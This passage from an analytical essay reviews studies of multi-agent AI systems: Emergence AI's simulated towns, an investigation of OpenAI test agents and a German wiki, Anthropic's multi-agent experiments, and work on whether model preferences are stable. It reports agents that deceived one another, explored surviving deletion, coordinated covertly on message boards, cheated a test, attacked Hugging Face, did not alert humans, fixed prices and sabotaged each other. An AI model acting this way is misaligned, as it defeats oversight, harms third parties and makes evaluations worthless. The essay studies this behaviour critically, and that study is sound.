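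Emergence's own May study is a reason for caution about the September figures. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag deceptive messages, then checked the flags against the platform's records. Of the 44 flags in the Gemini and mixed worlds, the records confirmed 17 and contradicted 10, and the other 17 couldn't be checked. Some of the false alarms were true statements about real thefts. A model may be better at judging whether a message is clear, but the September figures still need the same sort of check, against human readers.

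They also need a baseline. A message from a chat between surgeons or sailors can baffle an intelligent outsider. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London who read some of the transcripts, compared the agents' talk to professional jargon. If the same judge marked 30% of an engineering team's messages as unintelligible, the Claude figure would be unremarkable. Researchers could also give the judge a glossary of 50 terms and measure how much the share of unintelligible agent messages fell. A large fall would mean the agents were using unfamiliar words for understandable things.

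The Mistral world had the most repeated phrase, yet its share of unintelligible messages almost always stayed below 5%. A phrase can therefore spread throughout a group and still be clear to outsiders. The Insider also notes that the company's researchers don't treat shared jargon as evidence of deliberate concealment.

### What one run of a town can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the May study "several times" and published one representative run of each. They say that the broad outcome was the same every time, though the numbers varied. Outsiders can't check how similar the other runs were, because the released logs cover only the representative ones. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which examines the validity of claims about groups of language models, includes instructions for extracting details from published simulations. These require the answer "unclear" for any value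 that can't be determined with reasonable confidence, which would include the number of runs behind each Emergence World result.

A single run is particularly weak evidence about a word such as "cold hands". As with Pólya's urn, a second run could settle on a different outcome, so another Claude town might have said "fresh eyes" or used no special term. If "cold hands" appeared in eight towns out of ten, the model would have a tendency worth explaining. If the towns repeatedly used some term for independent review but the wording varied, the tendency would be to need a term for it.

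Readers can also mistake a small difference in a single run for a discovery. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents take on the norms of the agents around them. Their clearest case is Grok, whose rule-breaking fell from 4.6% of actions among other Grok agents to 0.4% in the mixed town. They report a slight rise for Claude, based on three violations in 8,168 actions. They say they make no statistical claims about the models and offer the results as illustrations.

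The simulated towns lack some comparisons that would be easy to add. Researchers could run ten agents in the same town with the same tasks but prevent them from reading each other's messages. Any expression that several agents still came to use would come from the model or the surroundings. In a second run, the agents could start without names, goals or backstories, and in a third, researchers could erase the agents' diaries every night.

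The agents' beliefs about their situation also matter. Barkley reports that when the agents believed humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion. They may have been playing the familiar role of a machine that resists shutdown. This behavior could be a real risk if a deployed agent came to the same belief, but it is weaker evidence of how agents behave when they think they are doing ordinary work.

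Emergence also has a commercial interest in the study's findings. SmarterArticles calls it a frontier AI laboratory, while Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, calls it an enterprise AI startup. The web page for *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's blog post about the May study, advertises "Verified, governed AI agents". Akkil and colleagues conclude that training alone can't make groups of agents safe and that software should block forbidden actions from outside the model. This may be good advice, but it comes from a company that sells verified agents. The company also benefits when its towns are dramatic enough to make the news. In its favour, it released the prompts and the logs, so a sceptic can find where a phrase first appears and read what came before it.

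### Agents with real goals in public

In Sage's AI Village, by contrast, the organisers give agents goals to pursue together, and the public can watch. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* argues for this kind of long, detailed observation on the grounds that groups of agents face pressures a single agent doesn't, and that agents will increasingly delegate work to each other and review it. Binksmith, who works on the Village, told Shaastra that it was more an ecosystem to observe than a controlled laboratory experiment.

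An observer of the Village can notice that agents have begun to use a term or divide up a job, and can trace how it happened. But the organisers set a goal for the whole group, which gives every agent a reason to help the others, so we can learn little from their cooperation about whether they would help each other without a shared goal. Observers also cannot return the Village to an earlier state and rerun it to see whether the same term would appear again.

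By contrast, Ashery and colleagues could repeat the naming game dozens of times and vary the wording, the letters and the group size, and consensus and bias kept appearing. But agents in the game can only choose a letter. A useful study would fall between these two designs, perhaps with three agents, one real job, no assigned characters and a hundred repetitions.

### Sharing a word without taking sides

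When agents keep using a word in the same sense, they have coordinated on its meaning. Each can predict how the others will read it, which makes joint work easier, including work that people wouldn't approve of. An engineer who sees a term like "cold read" spreading among agents has good reason to find out what it means.

Agents can settle on a common letter without caring about one another, because matching is rewarded. While designing the naming game's prompts, Ashery and colleagues found that agents often treated their partner as an opponent. Sometimes an agent knowingly took a loss to reduce the partner's score.

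The May version of the Claude town had the most confirmed deception of any town, even though its lack of crime and near-unanimous votes make it look like the best candidate for a loyal community. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, but according to the records it still had credits. Anyone who read only the messages might have thought the agent was in need, when it was exploiting the expectation that others would help.

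To show that a shared phrase reflects loyalty, researchers would need to see agents treat it as a sign of group membership. Suppose two newcomers with the same skills and need ask a Mistral town for credits, and only one of them writes "the ledger remembers". If the townspeople consistently gave that newcomer more, the phrase would be affecting whom they help. But they might find that newcomer easier to understand, or take the phrase as a promise to repay. To check, the researchers could have both newcomers use the phrase, and introduce one as a resident of the town and the other as a visitor from elsewhere.

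## Cooperation among OpenAI's agents in 2026

OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart when it tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, unlike Emergence AI, which gave its agents a shared town and expected them to talk. Many of OpenAI's agents still found a way to exchange messages. They worked together to cheat the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something useful there.

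Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July these agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

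OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of the total. The others may never have come across the board, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model and nearly all the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so agreement among them was largely between copies of the same model.

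### What the investigators could and couldn't see

The investigators had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. To check that the two matched, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. This is far better evidence of where the messages came from than anyone has for Moltbook.

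Interpreting the transcripts was harder. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, and the team couldn't rule out that it misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore easily have repeated an agent's flattering account of its own generosity.

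OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so many of the thoughts in the published report are paraphrases. A paraphrase that mentions "my peers" may not preserve the agent's own wording. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators couldn't query that model, and the role of training was outside the agreed scope. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

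### A message board that came back

In June, earlier agents left each other messages in one of OpenAI's internal systems. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which it says erased the messages. New tests started on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again on a new board. That evening an agent with no information about that board started another, which became the main one.

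This is close to a blank restart, so the cause must lie in the weights, the tasks or the tools. The tasks certainly contributed. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of them are impossible to complete in the way the instructions require, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat and came across the others had impossible tasks. The first message on the main board was a request for ideas. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May. So these models have a fairly stable habit of seeking out other agents, at least when they are stuck.

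It is less clear whether the habit is spontaneous. The task instructions didn't ask agents to help each other, and one agent noted this in its reasoning. But an OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. An agent that reached the board also found requests and assignments already there, and may have treated them as instructions.

### Handles, "peers" and "the collective"

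The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the label of its task. A later agent with the same task used PHASEONE with a different ending, and its reasoning shows that it did this to distinguish itself from the first. Three agents that shared a task number went by 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Agents in a small team sometimes used only letters. Some handles are harder to explain, such as LILY, which belonged to one of the attack's coordinators.

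Agents needed these handles, much like email addresses, to direct questions to each other and find the replies. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another because it had confused their handles. To prevent this, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Agents could do all of this without caring about their names. If an agent kept its handle after moving to a new task, or objected when someone renamed it, that would be better evidence that it cared about the name.

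Unlike the Lanterns, the agents did not give their whole group a proper name in any of the published messages. They used general words instead. One agent with a technical problem asked the "COLLECTIVE" whether anyone had seen the same thing, using the word as one might use "everyone" at the top of an email. Another of their words, "peer", is an ordinary computing term for a machine with the same standing as others on a network.

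In a few cases, agents used group words in their reasons for acting. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another was considering a risky experiment when it wrote, "We should obey collective". Researchers could test whether the words made a difference by replaying the transcript with "the collective" changed to "other programs on this server" and seeing whether the agent still agreed.

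The agents' excitement at finding each other also does not establish that they were relieved to have company. One that had discovered the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! We've found other agents!" But the agents wrote in the same style about technical results, and when a step in the attack succeeded, one wrote, "BOOM! It works." An agent with an impossible task also had a practical reason to be excited, because other agents might help with it.

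### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The analysts tagged every reason they found in each agent's reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer (the program that would grade the test), or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
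| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target of its own test reset | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the collective or reciprocity | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. Since only three agents lacked the scorer tag, at least 18 of the 21 that mentioned helping others also wanted information about the scorer. The analysts also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60 it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records, leaving about ten with other motives.

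The figure of 21 doesn't measure the share of agents that cared about others, because an agent can help without writing about it, or write about helping when something else determines its choice. It also covers only decisions to join the attack, not the everyday exchange of advice on the board. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, but a great many tags would have to be wrong to close the gap between 97 and 21.

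Nearly all these agents wanted the same information, and an agent that shares information still has it. Cooperation therefore requires little sacrifice and is useful even to an agent that is indifferent to the others. Mostly, agents posted what they knew and asked for nothing in return. The investigators found very few explicit trades, whereas agents that helped only in exchange for something would have bargained. In one trade, an agent offered to run a process for another if the other would do the same, and the other agent agreed.

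The investigators also did not notice any free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do the work everyone needed, though agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks. However, the investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including helping peers but not free-riding, so they were more likely to find generosity than selfishness.

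### What the sacrifices cost

Some agents had cheated to get the answer to their task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, notice the cheating and fail them, and they called themselves "poisoned". Other agents recruited them, and agents with little running time left, for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's run but would show the rest how the test worked.

An agent whose published handle begins with EARLY still had plenty of running time left and worried that an experiment would end its chance of passing. Other agents told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This case closely resembles the one in the i24NEWS story. Wijk and colleagues established that EARLY agreed, but they discovered the attempt late and couldn't determine how it went.

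Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining time, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. It apparently decided to go ahead, but the investigators aren't certain that it did.

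The clearest loss was an agent called 53927, which had little running time left when another agent urged it to try something that might crash it permanently. It announced the experiment and never reported back, and its transcript ends right afterwards. The other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test, so the group didn't treat its members as expendable whatever the result.

How much such a sacrifice reveals depends on what the agent thought it was giving up. Take an invented agent with a 2% chance of passing, which it will lose if it runs an experiment. The experiment has a 1% chance of working, and if it works, 300 other agents will each become 10 percentage points more likely to pass. The others' expected gain is

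0.01 × 300 × 0.10 = 0.3 passes

Let w be how much the agent values another agent's pass compared with its own. Helping is worthwhile if

w × 0.3 > 0.02

This holds whenever w is above about 0.07, so the agent may volunteer even if it values another's success only a fourteenth as much as its own. If it had a 90% chance of passing, it would volunteer only if w were above 3, that is, if it valued a stranger's success more than three times as much as its own. An agent that is sure to fail gives up nothing by volunteering, so even a slight inclination to do as others ask would be enough.

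EARLY described its utility as "near zero", which puts it close to the invented agent with the 2% chance. But the poisoned agents were wrong about their prospects. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI didn't use a scorer that read transcripts, so these agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. EARLY may therefore have given up an almost certain pass. If so, it sacrificed more than it realized, but the act was no more generous, because EARLY believed it had little to lose.

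An agent called 49903 proposed a way to collect information about the scorer at some risk to an agent's own result, and several others tried it. When its own turn came, 49903 was over 90% confident in the evidence for its answer. It estimated the risk of the experiment at perhaps more than 20% and thought the experiment would help in at most 5% of cases. Minutes before submitting, it withdrew its contribution rather than risk its own task.

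These cases fit a small but positive w, but there are only a handful of them, and AI analysts picked them out because they were interesting. OpenAI could run a better test on its existing transcripts by finding every agent that a recruiter approached and comparing how often agents volunteered at different estimates of their own chances of passing. If agents that expected to pass volunteered as often as those that expected to fail, having little to lose would be a poor explanation for volunteering.

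Self-interest alone doesn't explain all of the cooperation either, because some agents gave help that took little effort but brought them no obvious benefit. One agent set up a way to report on the scorer after its own run had ended, and noted that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the later agent with the same task because that agent had much more running time left. Others built tools for tasks that weren't theirs.

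The agents didn't always support each other. One noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, and decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first dropped the idea. But such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack.

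The agents also didn't report each other. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. The analysts' summary gives more mundane reasons for this than loyalty. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach a person, and some raised the problem on the message board instead.

### Testing Rubin's three explanations

The Tel Aviv sociologist Or Rubin proposed that the sacrifices might come from trained agreeableness, from human writing about solidarity, or from training that rewards groups of agents. The transcripts provide some evidence on each explanation.

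KAM1196A's case best supports agreeableness as an explanation, since the agent hesitated and then gave in to a persistent recruiter. But the recruiter also argued that KAM1196A was going to fail anyway. Researchers could separate the effect of pressure from that of the argument by replaying the transcript up to the decision. In one version, the recruiter would make the argument once and then leave the agent alone. In another, an equally persistent agent would urge it to save its run. An agreeable agent should go along with whoever is pushing, while one that had weighed the argument should change its mind if it learned that it still had a good chance of passing. Agreeableness also can't explain why agents posted so much information without any pressure.

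The agents could have learned to talk about sacrifice and fairness from human writing. But the recruiters had already posted "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" and "please honor commit" on the board before the agents repeated similar words, so an agent could also have taken them from its context window. One test would describe the same choice in two ways, with identical odds. In the first version, comrades would ask the agent to sacrifice itself for the team. In the second, a scheduler would offer to end a process early to collect data for 300 other processes. If agents volunteered far more often for the comrades, they would probably be continuing a familiar human story. If the wording made no difference, human writing would be a much less convincing explanation.

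The OpenAI researcher's remark gives the third explanation some specific support, though "in certain cases" is vague. It doesn't establish that the company rewarded agents for a shared result, as Rubin suggested. Comparing the model before and after its collaborative training would test the explanation, but only OpenAI could do this, and it says that it has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. Outsiders could still experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. If group rewards taught it to help other agents, it might help less when explicitly told that each agent is scored separately.

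Obedience may be a fourth explanation. The later PHASEONE agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced to it. An agent used to following instructions may carry out an assignment without asking whether the sender has authority. To test this, researchers could send the same request from a well-known coordinator and from a newcomer. If agents complied more often with the coordinator, that would suggest deference to rank, although it might also reflect trust in an agent with a good record.

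### The German wiki

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents coordinated there in May and June, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have noticed until late August.

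Much of the early evidence about who ran the agents was circumstantial. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, a Spanish version of the Reuters story, reports that about half the agents had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server records showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Anyone can choose a name that includes "OpenAI", and many companies use Azure, so the names and traffic would have been weak evidence without the visits.

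On 5 September, OpenAI said that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). This confirms that OpenAI's agents used the wiki, but not that they made all 15,000 edits. The evidence for other sites is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but that most of the new finds were small and nobody had yet linked most of the sites to a company.

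The volunteers' method could also make agents seem more alike than they are. One volunteer had his AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that researchers had found on the German wiki. Such a search mostly finds agents that use similar names and phrases, and misses others.

Researchers told Fortune (2026) that the wiki agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Their task was also different. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes it as a test of web research, for which the agents had permission to go online. So OpenAI's agents can pool information even when their task isn't to break into software.

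It is harder to infer motives from the wiki. Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" refer to a company and a job, and don't suggest a community of agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes one agent telling the others where to go "if this page vanishes" when a moderator began deleting pages. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, thought the messages resembled those of an underground network. But according to Axios, the agents were trading answers on a timed test, so they had a practical reason to keep the pages available. The public record consists mainly of their posts and doesn't include their chains of thought or scores, so it's impossible to say whether any agent was worse off for helping the others.

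### Anthropic's agents with a shared channel

OpenAI's agents had to find their own way to communicate. By contrast, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The agents built tools for themselves and specialised in different kinds of flaw, much as OpenAI's agents divided up their work.

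The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working alone found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. These rates overstate the group's advantage because roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had to search. Within those parts, Anthropic considered the two methods about equally efficient.

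Agents that depended on each other's work didn't always cooperate closely, even when they had a forum. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the shared code that never became part of the game, often because the changes conflicted. Those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning agents to teams made little difference.

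The agents also used private channels to serve their own interests. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". As with Opus 4.6's price-fixing in the simulated business, the instruction to maximise profit is enough to explain this. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total if neither betrays the other, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed each other at the same moment, and their total rewards fell.

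Copies of the same model even worked against each other when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic put three copies on a shared machine, where they could leave each other notes, and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies first sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs eventually ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

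OpenAI's agents had no such conflict, because one agent could pass its test without making another fail. Researchers could test how much their cooperation depended on this by giving groups of agents a message board and a set of harmless but very difficult puzzles. They would tell half the groups that everyone can pass and the other half that only one agent in ten can. If agents in the competitive groups kept posting their best ideas, a shared interest in passing would not explain why they helped.

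## Tests of whether a model's preferences are stable

OpenAI's agents made each choice once, in circumstances that outsiders can't recreate. Anyone with access to a model can test its preferences more thoroughly by offering it the same choice many times and varying the wording, the order of the options or the price. Researchers have done this with dozens of models, and how stable the preferences look depends a good deal on what the researchers varied.

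### Turning choices into a scale

Suppose the company offers a Lantern three jobs, two at a time. Job A is testing code with another Lantern, job B is testing it with an engineer, and job C is testing it alone. The agent picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. A random-utility model explains such percentages by giving each job a value that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The agent picks whichever job has the higher value at that moment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version in which each value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

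P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. If every variance is ½, the square root is 1, so A is 1 point above B, and B is half a point above C. A is therefore 1.5 points above C, and the scale predicts that the agent will pick A over C 93% of the time, even though nobody has tested that pair. If the agent usually picks C instead, no single scale fits its choices.

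Mazeika and colleagues tested the stated preferences of 18 openly available models and five commercial ones, using 500 short descriptions of hypothetical outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the team used a program to select which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar values or few comparisons so far. The model had to answer "A" or "B", usually ten times per question, and the team averaged the results over both orders of the outcomes.

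The larger models' answers were largely consistent with one another. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Estimates of an outcome's value from a model's internal activity were also more accurate for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

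This is good evidence of a consistent ranking, but the ranking may belong to a role the model is playing. The team also had a model answer as various American politicians, and the same method produced a ranking for each. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), while the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump hardly agreed (0.13). So a model can produce a set of values for whichever character the prompt gives it.

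### Lives, wellbeing and exchange rates

The most startling results came from comparing quantities, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on where the model's utility curves for the two showed equal utility. The same method implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AI agents' wellbeing above that of some people. In a preliminary test, models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiply.

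Because the curves are logarithmic, a slight preference can produce a large ratio. If two countries have the same a, a ratio of ten to one means that their curves differ in height by about 2.3a, since ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is small compared with the noise in the model's choices, that difference barely affects which country the model picks.

GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues trust the pattern in its choices more than the denial, but their critics suspect that the form of the question produced that pattern.

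### When the order or the wording decides

Suppose a model picks job A 80% of the time when A is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 55%, which looks like a slight preference for A. A model that picked A 55% of the time in either position would have the same average, so the average doesn't show the effect of order. The first model's results would make sense if, regardless of order, it picked A in 30% of cases and B in 20%, and in the other 50% it picked whichever job was listed first, whatever the jobs were.

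Mazeika and colleagues accept that a model can pick the same letter whichever order the options come in, and argue that this is how it expresses indifference when forced to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the preference scale better at predicting choices that had not been used to fit it.

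Averaging therefore seems to recover a real ranking, but the indifference explanation is less certain. A constant bias towards the first option would also decide choices between options the model valued almost equally, and would make no difference when the model strongly preferred one option. Removing that bias would improve the predictions whatever its cause.

Position bias can also distort the evidence for coherence. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer cyclical choices between Quora questions, but this trend weakened when they excluded the models with the strongest position bias. For work tasks from nine industries, the same exclusion left no clear trend.

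Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the answers GPT-4o could give when comparing lives in 11 of the countries from the exchange-rate experiment. When all four answers expressed a preference for one country or the other, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", the model chose it for every pair.

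GPT-4o's "no preference" answers weaken the claim that it values nationalities differently, but post-training tends to reward polite answers, and "no preference" is the polite answer here. Using unequal numbers of people would help show whether the model values lives equally or is only giving the polite answer. A model that values all lives equally should save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person, even if it can decline to choose. If it still answers "no preference", it is avoiding the question. The experiment only compared countries, so it does not test the claim about GPT-4o's own wellbeing.

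Khan and colleagues found other kinds of instability in five models. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In a separate test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

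By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. The two results are compatible because a list that includes both a $500,000 gift and an asteroid strike has gaps too large for a typing error to reverse. The overall ranking can stay stable while choices between nearly equal options change. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* draws a similar contrast on a larger scale.

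The 2026 study reports that the method is 97% consistent when the options swap places, but argues that the setting in which a model is deployed changes its preferences.

A model's choices can also depend on the language of the prompt. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas in Korean and in English. Changing the language shifted the probability of a given choice by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed between two and six choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined choices between short-term and long-term options and found that several model families were more sensitive to order and labels at some time horizons than at others.

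A model's preferences may also not fit a single scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of rankings predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does. Suppose a Lantern plays one of three characters at random. One ranks the jobs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each character is consistent, but the combined results show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each two thirds of the time. A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent had incoherent preferences.

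### Comparing words with choices

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did. The researchers asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about, and recorded the most common themes. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. Each model then controlled an agent that could move between four virtual rooms and read letters. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests, while those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The agent visited all four rooms first, and the researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions.

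In two further versions, rooms cost or earned coins once the agent had read four letters. In one, the preferred room cost 20 coins and the critical room cost 2. In the other, the preferred room paid 2 coins and the critical room paid 20. Each model had ten sessions of each version. The table gives the average number of letters each model read in the preferred room, followed by the average for the critical room.

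| Model | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read more letters in their preferred room than in any other (on average, 42% and 55% of their reading, respectively), while Sonnet 3.7 showed little preference. Sonnet 4's preference almost vanished when its preferred room cost coins, and reversed when the critical room paid the most. Only Opus 4 read the most letters in its preferred room in all three versions, though only narrowly when the critical room paid the most.

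It's unclear what Opus 4 gave up. The coins could only be used to enter rooms, and when rooms had a price, the agent started with 200 coins. One payment let it read as many letters as it liked. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never gave the agents a reason to save or spend. Some agents walked in and out of the critical room to collect coins without reading anything, so they didn't have to choose between money and letters. In a better test, reading the preferred letters would take time the agent needed for a job it was trying to finish.

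Wang and colleagues' models at least had to do the work they chose. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A habit like this could affect the Lanterns' reviews if they avoided files where they expected to find a colleague's mistakes.

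A model's choice of task doesn't show how hard it will work for what it prefers. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. That result counts against treating a high rank on a preference scale as a sign of strong motivation.

Models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-ratings on four traits with their responses to described situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher self-ratings were associated with lower behaviour scores.

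*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined whether models know more about themselves than about other models. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). A model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. When a Lantern explains what it would do for a colleague, it may therefore mostly be describing what AI models tend to do. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted.

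### Welfare questionnaires and interviews

Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a 42-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure wellbeing in people. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 runs, but it averaged 204 when the researchers asked it to put its answers in a block of computer code. Sonnet 3.7 rose from 210 to 253 when it had to judge an unrelated dialogue before each item, and Sonnet 4 rose from 170 to 198 when the instructions gave it a dislike of cats.

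The scores hardly varied within each version. Opus 4's standard deviation was under 5 points, so asking for a code block moved its average by more than five standard deviations. A researcher who repeated only the original version would have called the score very stable. Repeating an identical question measures how predictable a model is, and the researcher has to change something irrelevant to test whether the answer depends on the question's content.

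Developers' training also determines which models answer such questions at all. Most of the commercial models that Tagliabue and Dung tried refused 80% to 100% of the time, which the researchers attribute to training that discourages emotional or introspective descriptions of AI. They therefore picked models without that training, so their results can't represent models in general.

Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its own models, including one in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, the company had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. The best predictors of a choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first to clearly prefer tasks with a lot of autonomy. Since Anthropic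 trains its models to be helpful and harmless, a stable preference for helpful and harmless tasks may simply mean that the training worked.

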